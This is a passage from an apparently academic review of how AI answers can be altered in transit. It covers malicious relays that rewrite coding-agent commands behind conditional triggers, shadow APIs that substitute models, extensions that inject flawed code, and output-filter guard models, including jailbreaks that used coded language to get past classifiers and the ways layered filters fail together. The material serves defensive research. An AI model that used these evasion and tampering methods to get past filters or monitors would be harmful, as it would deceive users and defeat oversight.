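Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment techniques could make future AI easier to misuse, which might support part of the premise. The AI they have in mind surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. Without alignment techniques, such a system would be too unpredictable to be of much use to a malicious person. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes it useful, while training for harmlessness works against misuse. They call the matter "necessarily speculative".

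For value editing, this suggests that a model is a good source of corrections largely because it follows instructions well. Alignment training teaches models to follow instructions, so in this sense alignment helps the adversary. But following instructions is a different part of alignment from holding the political or moral values that the editor reverses. A model that followed instructions but lacked those values would correct text at least as readily, and would also write the slanted version on request.

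### Objections

An adversary can get training pairs without an aligned model. People have written corrections by hand, and open models can supply both halves of a pair. But West and Aydin claim that better alignment makes editing easier, which could be true even if editing were already possible by other means. Their claim depends on aligned models giving noticeably better or cheaper pairs than the alternatives, and so far only reasoning supports it.

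Recognising bad text is also different from being disposed to write it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate mechanisms for recognising harm and for refusing. A model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. This separation doesn't prevent a value editor from working, since the aligned model only has to recognise the slant and remove it, and the editor writes the bad text. But it does cast doubt on premise 3, because if developers can strengthen refusal without improving recognition, a better-aligned model won't necessarily write better corrections.

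Nobody appears to have published a study that varies how well aligned the source model is and then tests the resulting editor. The claim is therefore untested rather than refuted, and West and Aydin themselves ask other researchers to formalise the paradox and investigate it systematically.

They could also answer many criticisms by pointing to the word "may", which appears in both their subtitle and their main statement of the paradox. That is reasonable for a warning in an opinion piece, but a claim that something may happen is compatible with almost any result. They also don't hedge throughout. They write that a better-aligned model "will" correct text more eagerly and precisely, and in the caption to their drawing they present a better-aligned model as easier to subvert through its internals, its prompts or its outputs, with no "may". They don't provide the evidence that these stronger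 statements need.

### "Model raising"

Aydin and colleagues compare current alignment to putting lipstick on a pig. They propose building in values from the start, which they call "model raising". They want to rewrite the pre-training text as the experiences of a single "I", who reads books, learns from trusted teachers and talks with family. Before the first line of *Moby Dick*, for example, this "I" would mention reading the book today. The text would also progress from simple lessons to difficult ethical dilemmas. Existing language models would probably have to do the rewriting because there is so much text.

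Aydin and colleagues expect that knowledge, skills and values would then be much harder to separate, though they report no experiment. If they are right, premise 2 would be undercut, because the model would no longer contain a neatly isolated distinction to invert.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The benefit shrank after post-training but did not disappear. This supports starting early, although adding some documents is a much milder change than rewriting everything in the first person.

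Model raising would not stop an editor outside the model, but it might affect the pairs used to train one, a possibility Aydin and colleagues do not discuss. A raised model would presumably still agree to remove propaganda from a text, perhaps more readily than today's chatbots. By West and Aydin's reasoning, its corrections would then make better training pairs. But if its values and knowledge really were hard to separate, it might change facts and tone along with the slant, which would make the pairs worse. Researchers could test which of these happens.

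### The missing experiment

To test premise 3, researchers would keep the editor fixed and vary the alignment of the model that supplies its training pairs. They could start from one pre-trained model and give copies of it different amounts of alignment training, with the least aligned copy trained only to follow instructions. An old chatbot and a new one would also differ in general ability, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of alignment. Researchers could use a separate editing task that doesn't involve values, such as making a formal letter casual, to check that the copies are equally skilled.

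Each copy would then correct the same slanted texts. The slant could be about something harmless, such as a fictional town's quarrel over a tram line, so nobody has to build a working propaganda tool. For each copy, the researchers would train the same small editor on the same number of pairs and repeat the training several times. Repetition matters because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models showed emergent misalignment in only one of two runs.

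Finally, the researchers would apply every editor to the same neutral answers, none of which the editors had seen in training. Let *a* be the source model's level of alignment, *S*(*a*) the average change in stance toward the target, and *C*(*a*) the share of the original content that survives. Both measures are needed because an editor can produce a large change in stance by rewriting the whole answer. People who don't know which editor wrote each text should score at least a sample, since language models often misjudge mild stances.

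If West and Aydin are right, either *S* or *C* should rise with *a* while the other holds steady. Flat curves would mean alignment makes no difference to the editor. If both fell, better alignment would be making the pairs worse, perhaps because the model corrects too much.

The researchers would have to count refusals separately, because training sets of equal size would hide them. A copy that refuses a third of the texts is a poor source of pairs, even if the pairs it does produce are excellent. They should also train the same editor on pairs written by people, and on slanted texts that an unaligned model wrote directly. If those editors did just as well, better alignment could improve the pairs without giving an adversary a practical advantage.

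## Has anyone been caught changing answers in transit?

Some relays have been caught changing answers that contain commands for a coding agent. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported nine relays that had replaced a model's commands with malicious ones. Other researchers have found relays that appear to serve a different model from the one they sell, and journalists have watched a chatbot delete its own answers. Nobody appears to have documented a value editor in use, such as the wrapper in case B that changes the slant of political answers, but none of the published tests was designed to find one.

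### Nine relays that altered commands

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free relays from public online communities. Crosley (2026) describes the procedure in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a commentary on the full paper. The researchers opened an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it on realistic tasks, such as installing software and handling files. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage malicious code can do. It carried out every command the relay returned, while the sandbox recorded network connections, changed files and new processes. A separate analysis agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice.

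Tool calls are the structured instructions that an agent's software carries out. A relay counted as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call so that the agent would run a command or install a software package that an attacker controlled. Nine of the 428 relays (2.1%) did this, one paid and eight free.

According to Crosley, two of the free relays hid what they were doing. One left the first 50 requests alone. The other altered commands only when an agent seemed to be working without human confirmation on a project in one of two programming languages. A short test would have found nothing wrong with either. Liu and colleagues accept that other relays may have had triggers their tests never set off, so their count of nine is a minimum.

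The researchers also let the relays see some planted secrets. Seventeen free relays used monitored credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. These cases show that some operators exploit the plain text they hold, but they don't count as further cases of editing, because a relay can steal a secret without changing an answer.

Users can also end up with an untrustworthy relay they didn't choose. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and other people found them and built them into their own routes. The decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or computers. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. Anyone controlling the decoys could have changed those commands.

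In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, the free relay program. Help Net Security reports that the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. Neither Help Net Security nor Crosley mentions the attackers changing any answers.

Fu and colleagues discuss the nine relays alongside an experiment by Luo and colleagues. The experiment showed that a relay can change a model's answers, and Liu and colleagues add that some relays on the open market do so. They also tested three user-side defences, none of which can prove that a command came from the model.

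### Twenty relays with no confirmed injection

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays in October 2026 and published their results in November. The relays sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, or both. For each model on each relay, the researchers scheduled 50 requests for code or setup instructions, and they sent the same requests to the official services for comparison. They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

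Software searched the answers for unexpected packages, web addresses, risky commands and encoded text. It flagged 91 of the 3,332 answers that came through relays. The researchers read each one in context and judged them all harmless. In the first round, the software also flagged 16 answers from the official services, so a flag alone was not evidence of tampering.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
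|---|---|---|
| Relays | 28 paid, 400 free | 20 paid |
| Where they found them | Mostly Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | Chatbot recommendations, community lists, English web searches |
| Task | A coding agent working through realistic tasks | Separate requests for code or setup instructions |
| Commands that came back | Run in a sandbox | Never run |
| Planted secrets | Cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency wallet | None |
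| Confirmed injection | 9 relays | None in 3,332 answers |

The two results are compatible. Eight of the nine injecting relays were free, and Wu and colleagues tested no free relays. Most of the relays they tested also had to offer an English interface, public prices and payment by card or PayPal to be included. An operator who meets those conditions probably is easier to trace and has more to lose than one who gives away access in a chat group.

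Chance could explain the rest. If 1 in 28 paid relays injects code, and Wu and colleagues would have caught any that did, the probability of finding none among 20 relays is (27/28)²⁰, or about 48%.

Finding no alterations in 3,332 answers is weaker evidence than it looks. If relays altered each answer independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no alterations in *n* answers would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 3,332, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.09%, the upper limit Wu and colleagues give. They warn that this limit assumes the answers are independent. Answers from one relay probably aren't, because an honest operator leaves all of them alone. Treating each of the 20 relays as a single observation raises the limit to about 14%. That figure still assumes a random sample and perfect detection, and the study had neither.

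The tasks differed too. Wu and colleagues sent each request separately and ran no tools, so a relay that alters only an agent's commands had nothing to alter. Each relay received 185 scheduled requests per model in a round, including quiz questions, so one set to tamper only after 50 requests could have reached that threshold. A relay set to tamper only with unsupervised agents would not have tampered with any answers. Wu and colleagues say their result is consistent with the attacks Liu and colleagues found, and that nobody should pool the two sets of rates.

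They did find a different problem with tool calls. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from a single relay, even though the requests had disabled tool calls. All 30 named a placeholder tool that does nothing. The official services returned none, and in the second round the relays returned none either. A relay may have inserted the calls, the model behind it may have ignored the instruction, or the calls may have appeared when the relay converted the answer to another format. These cases show that relays don't always deliver what the customer asked for, but not that anyone edited an answer.

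### Selling one model and serving another

The best-documented complaint against relays is that they swap the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models, often in regions the provider doesn't serve, without documenting where the answers come from. In papers from two major conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models over the internet, 21 of which relied on at least one shadow API. By following the addresses in public code, they identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers.

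The researchers tested three of the services in depth. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which tries to recognise a model from its characteristic responses. Of the 24 model connections they checked, 11 failed and another three differed substantially from the official model.

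A failed check doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues treat a result as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they say even a match supports that conclusion without proving it. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that an auditor who sees only answers can't distinguish a different model from the right model with hidden instructions, a search tool or changed settings. In their experiments, small changes to the settings made some models fail the test.

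Other audits have found similar discrepancies. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, asked about obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows, where each model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Seven of 28 connections on six platforms didn't match the advertised model. Wu and colleagues flagged nine of their 20 relays for differences in accuracy. Seven of the nine charged less than the official price. One of the others began to make odd mistakes in the second round. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. That could happen if the relay sent some of its traffic to an older model.

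Substitution differs from editing because the customer gets an unedited answer from a model other than the one they paid for. If *m* is the advertised model and *x* is the question, an editor changes *m*'s answer and delivers *e*(*m*(*x*)). A relay that substitutes another model *m*′ delivers *m*′(*x*) and may never send *x* to *m*. The substituted answer may also be well aligned by the standards of whoever trained *m*′.

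The motives also differ, because substituting a cheaper model saves the relay money on every request, while running an editor adds a cost. Frequent substitution is therefore weak evidence that relays also edit answers for political reasons. It does show that operators can misdescribe what they deliver and still keep their customers, including researchers who published results believing they had tested a particular model.

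A wrapper could also use substitution to slant its answers, by sending political questions to a model trained on the official line and everything else to the better commercial model. Even without a value editor, readers would get much the same mixture of useful answers and propaganda. An audit made up of quiz questions would miss this, because those questions would all go to the advertised model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a relay may choose a model based on the content of the request.

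### Flawed code that programmers did not notice

Whether a change in transit is caught depends partly on whether the recipient notices anything. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21 volunteers, most of them graduate students with formal security training. Each had to use ChatGPT to write two short programs, one that stored website comments in a database and one that encrypted text. The researchers had secretly arranged for security flaws to get into the code.

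For 13 participants, the flaws came through a browser extension. ChatGPT's answer stayed unchanged on the screen, but the code participants pasted into their own work was a different version written by another model. Ten of these participants submitted programs with both flaws. For the other eight participants, the researchers had altered the ChatGPT account settings, and seven submitted programs with both flaws.

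Only the extension changed anything after ChatGPT had answered. The account settings added hidden instructions to the prompt, so ChatGPT wrote the flawed code itself. An output filter at OpenAI could therefore have inspected the flawed code only in the settings experiment.

The extension also makes it useless to review the answer in the browser before copying it, because the copied code differs from the code on screen. Only two of the 21 participants reported anything odd. One submitted clean code but assumed that the strange text was left over from a previous participant, and the other submitted code that still contained the flaws.

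The groups were too small to show which kind of tampering is harder to notice. The study also had no comparison group that used ChatGPT without interference, which matters because ChatGPT sometimes writes insecure code on its own. Participants knew that nobody would deploy their programs, so they had less reason to check them than a programmer at work, whose colleagues and automated tests might also catch a flaw. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect that users will spot altered answers themselves.

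These were staged attacks. Ryu and colleagues argue that criminals could distribute an extension like theirs, since real malicious extensions have reached millions of people. The crimes they list for such extensions include stealing login data, spying and fraud, but they give no example of an extension in circulation that alters a chatbot's code.

### A chatbot that deletes its own answers

Providers also replace answers after generation, sometimes while the user is watching. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on the app and website of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When a user asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to write about the 1989 massacre. It then deleted the text and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope".

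Other journalists saw the same thing with different subjects. The German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan's status, and the chatbot generated an answer that disappeared seconds later. International Business Times asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang and got an accurate list of many of the allegations, which a stock message then replaced. The publication cited a report by the news agency AFP that Chinese rules require AI to conform to "core socialist values".

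Other Chinese services besides DeepSeek block sensitive subjects. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines how several chatbots carry out the censorship the law requires. Censored Planet Lab's slides on the study list stock messages and error codes, some of which explicitly mention a content filter. At least one message is a complaint about the user's question, so a block doesn't always mean that the service has withdrawn an answer.

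The deletions are the clearest public evidence that someone changes a chatbot's answers after the model has begun to write them, but they differ from value editing in almost every other way. The service itself replaces the answer to enforce the rules it operates under, which brings the output closer to the provider's policy. The stock message keeps none of the original content. The user can watch this happen because the app displays the text as the model writes it. If the app waited until its checks had finished, the user would see only the stock message and couldn't tell a deleted answer from an ordinary refusal.

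Some of DeepSeek's answers look like the work of a value editor, but a model can also learn to write this way in training. When DW asked in Chinese about Taiwan's political parties, the chatbot replied with official slogans. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 sensitive questions to DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. The model refused outright in only 0.5% of cases, but in 12.9% it gave a formulaic answer that was positive about China and didn't accurately address the question.

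*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pattern that looks even more like editing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often mentioned sensitive terms in the reasoning and left them out of the answer. The paper attributes this to filtering or alignment inside the system that generates the answer. If that is right, the terms are already missing from *y*, and their absence doesn't show whether anyone changed *y* afterwards.

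### Why a value editor could have gone unnoticed

No value editor has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none exist because nobody has searched for one. Liu and colleagues looked for malicious commands, so they would have missed a relay that changed only the explanation around a command. Wu and colleagues screened for suspicious code and checked factual questions. The audits for substitution used exam questions, obscure facts and similar probes. None of these tests would have detected a value editor that changed only political answers.

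The researchers also examined relays, which mostly serve programmers. The wrapper in case B would be a public website for readers in one country, perhaps in a language that the auditors don't speak. It might treat visitors from abroad differently, and Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States. Editing of the kind in case C, on a user's own computer, would never show up in a survey of services.

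A direct test would be to put the same political questions many times to a wrapper and to the provider whose model it claims to use, then compare the stance of the answers. A consistent difference would show that the wrapper's readers get a different account of events, but hidden instructions to the model or a substitute model could also cause this. To confirm that the wrapper edited the model's answers, someone would need both the answer the provider sent and the one the reader received. The provider may have a record of the first and the reader has the second, but the reader's questions pass through the wrapper, and the provider doesn't know who the reader is.

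## What can an output filter see, and how well does it work?

An output filter evaluates only the text it receives and has no record of any earlier changes to it. Most current filters score how likely the text is to be harmful. They pass text that scores below a threshold and block or replace the rest.

### From a score to a decision

Some filters score the answer *y* alone, while others score the question *x* and the answer together. "Yes, twice a day" could be sound medical advice or dangerous, depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past an earlier Anthropic filter by having the model answer in coded language, which looked harmless without the question that explained the code. The newer filter described in the paper scores the question and answer together.

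Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guard model from Alibaba, flags a prompt at a score of 0.5 but an answer only at 0.8, so blocking an answer requires more certainty. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also from Alibaba, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. Text with that label counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

A filter can also work without a score. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a mechanism that enforces a narrow list of written rules exactly. Unlike a trained guard model, it can't recognise a paraphrase or take context into account.

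### Filtering an answer as it appears

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A filter that waits for the whole answer must either delay the display or let the user read text that it may later withdraw, as DeepSeek's users saw. Many newer filters therefore run during generation. *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines the task as judging the token *y*ₜ at each step *t*, given the question and all earlier tokens, after which generation either continues or stops. The filter cannot see later tokens, so it may have to judge half a sentence.

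Developers deal with this in different ways. *SentGuard* (2026) buffers text and checks each sentence before releasing it, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgement. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look harmful. According to its developers, it scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete answers. In their test on 813 answers where people had marked the first harmful sentence, its first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time.

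Stopping an answer doesn't take back the part already sent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an error in the set-up let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged harmful text. One tester's report looked like a complete success until the researchers traced it to this error.

### Recall, false positives and rare harm

Two rates describe a filter at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Neither gives the probability that a flagged answer is harmful, called precision, because this also depends on how common harm is. If a fraction π of all answers are harmful, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

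precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 95% of harmful answers and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flagged answers, or 8.7%, would be harmful.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented rates to show the direction of this tradeoff.

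| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful answers missed, per million answers | Harmless answers flagged, per million answers | Flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 44% |

Published tests can hide this problem because they contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard model had 96.7% recall, 99.0% precision and a false-positive rate of 9.05% on the WildJailbreak prompt set. That precision depends on the make-up of the evaluation set, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives as 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and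 false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.1%.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built filters for real traffic. They start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes training examples based on the list, and the researchers use these to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and generation stops if the estimate crosses a set threshold.

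The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it. About 183 of them were active, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, and none of them found one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable in practice.

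A later version, trained on a chemical-weapons constitution, was much less disruptive. The researchers set its thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks while holding false positives below fixed limits. The model blocked 95% of the test attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. The human testers never attacked this version, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is evidence only about the much stricter prototype.

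Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the testers' attack prompts. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers, so the prompt classifier accounted for most of the reduction on this sample.

The 2026 system uses two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's own internal activity. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed that activity in order to write the answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

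*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

This arrangement makes rare harm easier to handle. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored answers in the background. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of those flags would be correct, even if the system caught every harmful query. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that rebuilt version, the new system reduces refusals modestly and computing overhead greatly, to 3.5% of the rebuilt version's.

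Testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new system is probably stronger, but one weakness is too few to be sure. If attempts were independent and the old rate still applied, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. These results all come from Anthropic and concern attacks that make the model itself write harmful text.

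### Open guard models

Anyone can download an open guard model, so outsiders can test it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on answers from four models, two of which had been altered to stop them refusing. About 45% of the answers were unsafe. The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance of errors when judging answers, missing 10.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 14.8% of the safe ones. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged a lot of safe text, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 missed a lot of unsafe text.

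The usual summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The next table compares two sets of F1 scores on English answers, one from Qwen3Guard's developers and one from the independent test.

| Guard model | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, average of seven test sets | Wu, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 83.9% | 82.1% |
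| WildGuard | 79.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.5% | 64.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 62.2% | 55.1% |

Qwen3Guard still performed well, even though its developers had raised its reported average by using whichever of its two modes scored better on each test set. On one set of prompts, strict mode scored 91.4% and loose mode 76.0%. On another, strict mode scored 68.8% and loose mode 81.3%. The people who labelled the two sets had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

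In the independent test, three language models voted on which answers were unsafe. One of them was a Qwen model. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard are also built on Qwen models, so their high scores may partly reflect judgements they share with that voter. None of the 18 guard models scored above 43% on answers to requests that attackers had disguised by encoding them.

Over-refusal can be much higher than the averages on some test sets. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 54.9% of 532 examples that a public test set had labelled safe. This figure comes from the developers of a competing classifier, but an earlier version of their own classifier flagged 47.4% of the same examples.

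A guard model also takes time and computing power to run. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its model, with 0.3 billion parameters, averaged 82.7% on answers, compared with 84.1% for the largest Qwen3Guard, with delays up to 16.6 times shorter than those of larger guard models. If independent tests confirm these results, a filter small enough for an ordinary laptop could perform about as well as one that needs a server.

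### Which filters receive the edited answer

The next table shows when a filter receives the edited answer *y*+, for each combination of filter position and edit position.

| Filter position | Edit at the provider | Edit at a relay or wrapper | Edit on the reader's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, if the filter runs after the edit | No | No |
| Relay | Yes | Only if the filter runs after the edit | No |
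| Reader's device | Yes | Yes | Only if the filter runs after the edit |

In cases A and B, where a relay alters a command or a wrapper changes the slant of an answer, a filter at that point could receive *y*+. However, the operator who makes the edit also decides whether to run the filter and whether to act on its result. In a chain of relays, an honest operator closer to the reader could check the output of a dishonest one. A filter on the reader's device is more useful because the relay's operator can't switch it off, though in case C, the users who edit answers for themselves can.

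A filter on the reader's side also can't use the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system. The probe reads the model's internal activity as it generates *y*, which exists only on the provider's servers and doesn't reflect later edits. A filter on a laptop has to evaluate the text with a separate model, as the open guard models do.

Even a filter that catches harmful text may not show the reader where the problem is. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested whether guard models could identify the words that justified their verdicts. On answers, the best model scored only 13.7% for overlap between the words it picked and the correct passages. A reader who gets a warning would still have to search the answer for the altered phrase or command.

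### Edits that fit no harm category

A filter on the reader's device would receive the altered command or the slanted sentence but might not flag either, because guard models learn to recognise listed kinds of harm. Qwen3Guard's categories for answers are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution is narrower, with forbidden topics such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

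"Putin was provoked into a special operation in Ukraine" doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. The closest is politically sensitive topics, which Qwen3Guard's developers define as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures that are "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public. But saying that somebody was provoked is a judgement about blame, which is hard to prove false. Bias is listed under unethical acts, but alongside discrimination, hate speech and insults, which are far more blatant than the change in this sentence.

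A filter does better on political answers when it has a category for politics. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 90.4% in strict mode on its developers' own collection of Chinese answers about sensitive political topics, while the other guard models scored between 17.5% and 46.5%. But somebody has to decide which political claims count as false, and the state in case B could train a filter that flags the neutral sentence and passes the slanted one.

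Altered commands are difficult for a different reason. The cybersecurity category that Wu, Chen and colleagues use covers the design of malicious code, such as viruses. But if a relay changes the name of the software package that an agent installs, the malicious code is in the package, and the command looks like a legitimate one. A filter that also reads the question could notice the change if the developer had asked for a particular package, but if the developer had left the choice to the agent, the filter would have nothing to compare the command with.

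If edited answers receive the same distribution of scores as ordinary harmless answers, such a filter flags both equally often, so its recall for edits equals its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 1 edit in 1,000. A lower threshold would catch more edits, but it would also block an equally large share of harmless answers.

A developer could add a category for slanted language or risky commands. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, another open guard model, judges text against any written policy its user supplies. But a broad category would probably cause many more false alarms than Anthropic's narrow one, because ordinary answers often contain political judgements and installation commands, while few ordinary conversations are about purifying restricted chemicals.

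Even a filter that judged content perfectly would miss some edits. A model might write that Putin "was provoked into" the war if a user asked for the Russian government's view, so the same words could be the model's own answer in one conversation and an edit in another. A content filter has to treat the two alike when the question and text are the same, so telling them apart requires evidence of where the text came from.

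## Do filters share the weaknesses of the models they guard?

When a jailbreak gets a model to write harmful text, an output filter helps only if it detects the harm that the model failed to avoid. When an answer is edited in transit, the model has made no mistake, but two filters can share a weakness. A second filter on the reader's device adds protection only if it flags edited answers that the first filter passed. In both situations, two layers that rarely fail may still fail on the same cases.

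### How often two layers fail together

Let *p* be the share of bad cases that one layer misses and *q* the share that the other misses. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers miss cases independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share of bad cases that both miss is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The term *pq* is the rate at which both layers fail if they are independent, and the other term adds the effect of correlation. If each layer misses 5%, *pq* is 0.25% and the square root is 4.75%.

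| Correlation *r* | Cases both layers miss | Share of one layer's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

At *r* = 0.5, about ten times as many cases get past both layers as would if the layers were independent. The second layer is still worth having because it nearly halves the misses, but an independent second layer would reduce them twentyfold.

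*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out two limits of the formula. It applies to layers that judge the same input in parallel, but in practice one layer may change what the next receives. Also, *r* can reach 1 only if *p* and *q* are equal, because whatever the correlation, the cases both layers miss can't outnumber the cases the more accurate layer misses.

### Four routes to a shared error

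Developers often make a guard model by further training a general-purpose language model, so a filter and the chatbot it guards may share a base model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) traces ShieldGemma-2 to Gemma 2 and MD-Judge to Mistral-7B. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues built filters from small Claude Haiku models to guard the larger Claude Opus 4. If a shared base model has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to take together, the chatbot may recommend the combination and the filter may pass the answer. Guards can also inherit chatbot behavior. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that two guard models sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

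A filter and the model it guards may have different base models but still learn from the same web pages or safety datasets. If most of that text uses one side's name for a disputed territory, both may treat the name as neutral and miss the slant in an answer that uses it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that filters trained on two datasets with a similar imbalance shared a flaw in judging some harmful answers, while filters trained on more varied data largely lacked it.

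Developers also use language models to label training data for other models, so a chatbot and its filter can pick up the same mistake from the same labelling model or from similar ones. If the labelling model treats a calm, professional tone as a sign of safety, a chatbot trained on its preferences may give dangerous advice in that tone, and a filter trained on its labels may let that advice through. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related bias in language models used as judges. They favoured models trained on data from a generator related to the judge. The judge and generator were either the same model, members of the same family, or models where one was derived from the other.

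A model and a filter that follow the same written policy share its gaps. If the policy forbids hate speech but doesn't mention slanted accounts of a war, the model can write one and the filter can let it through without either violating the policy. Training them to follow the policy more accurately wouldn't help.

Layers can also fail together without any of these links, because some cases are hard for any safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an open model protected by each of seven safeguards in turn. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, failures had an average correlation of 0.585. After allowing for how easily each harmful request succeeded against the unprotected model, the correlation fell to 0.171. These values can't go into the formula, because each safeguard faced prompts written to defeat it rather than a common set. A high correlation is therefore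 weak evidence of shared training unless researchers have allowed for the difficulty of the requests.

### Tests on safety filters

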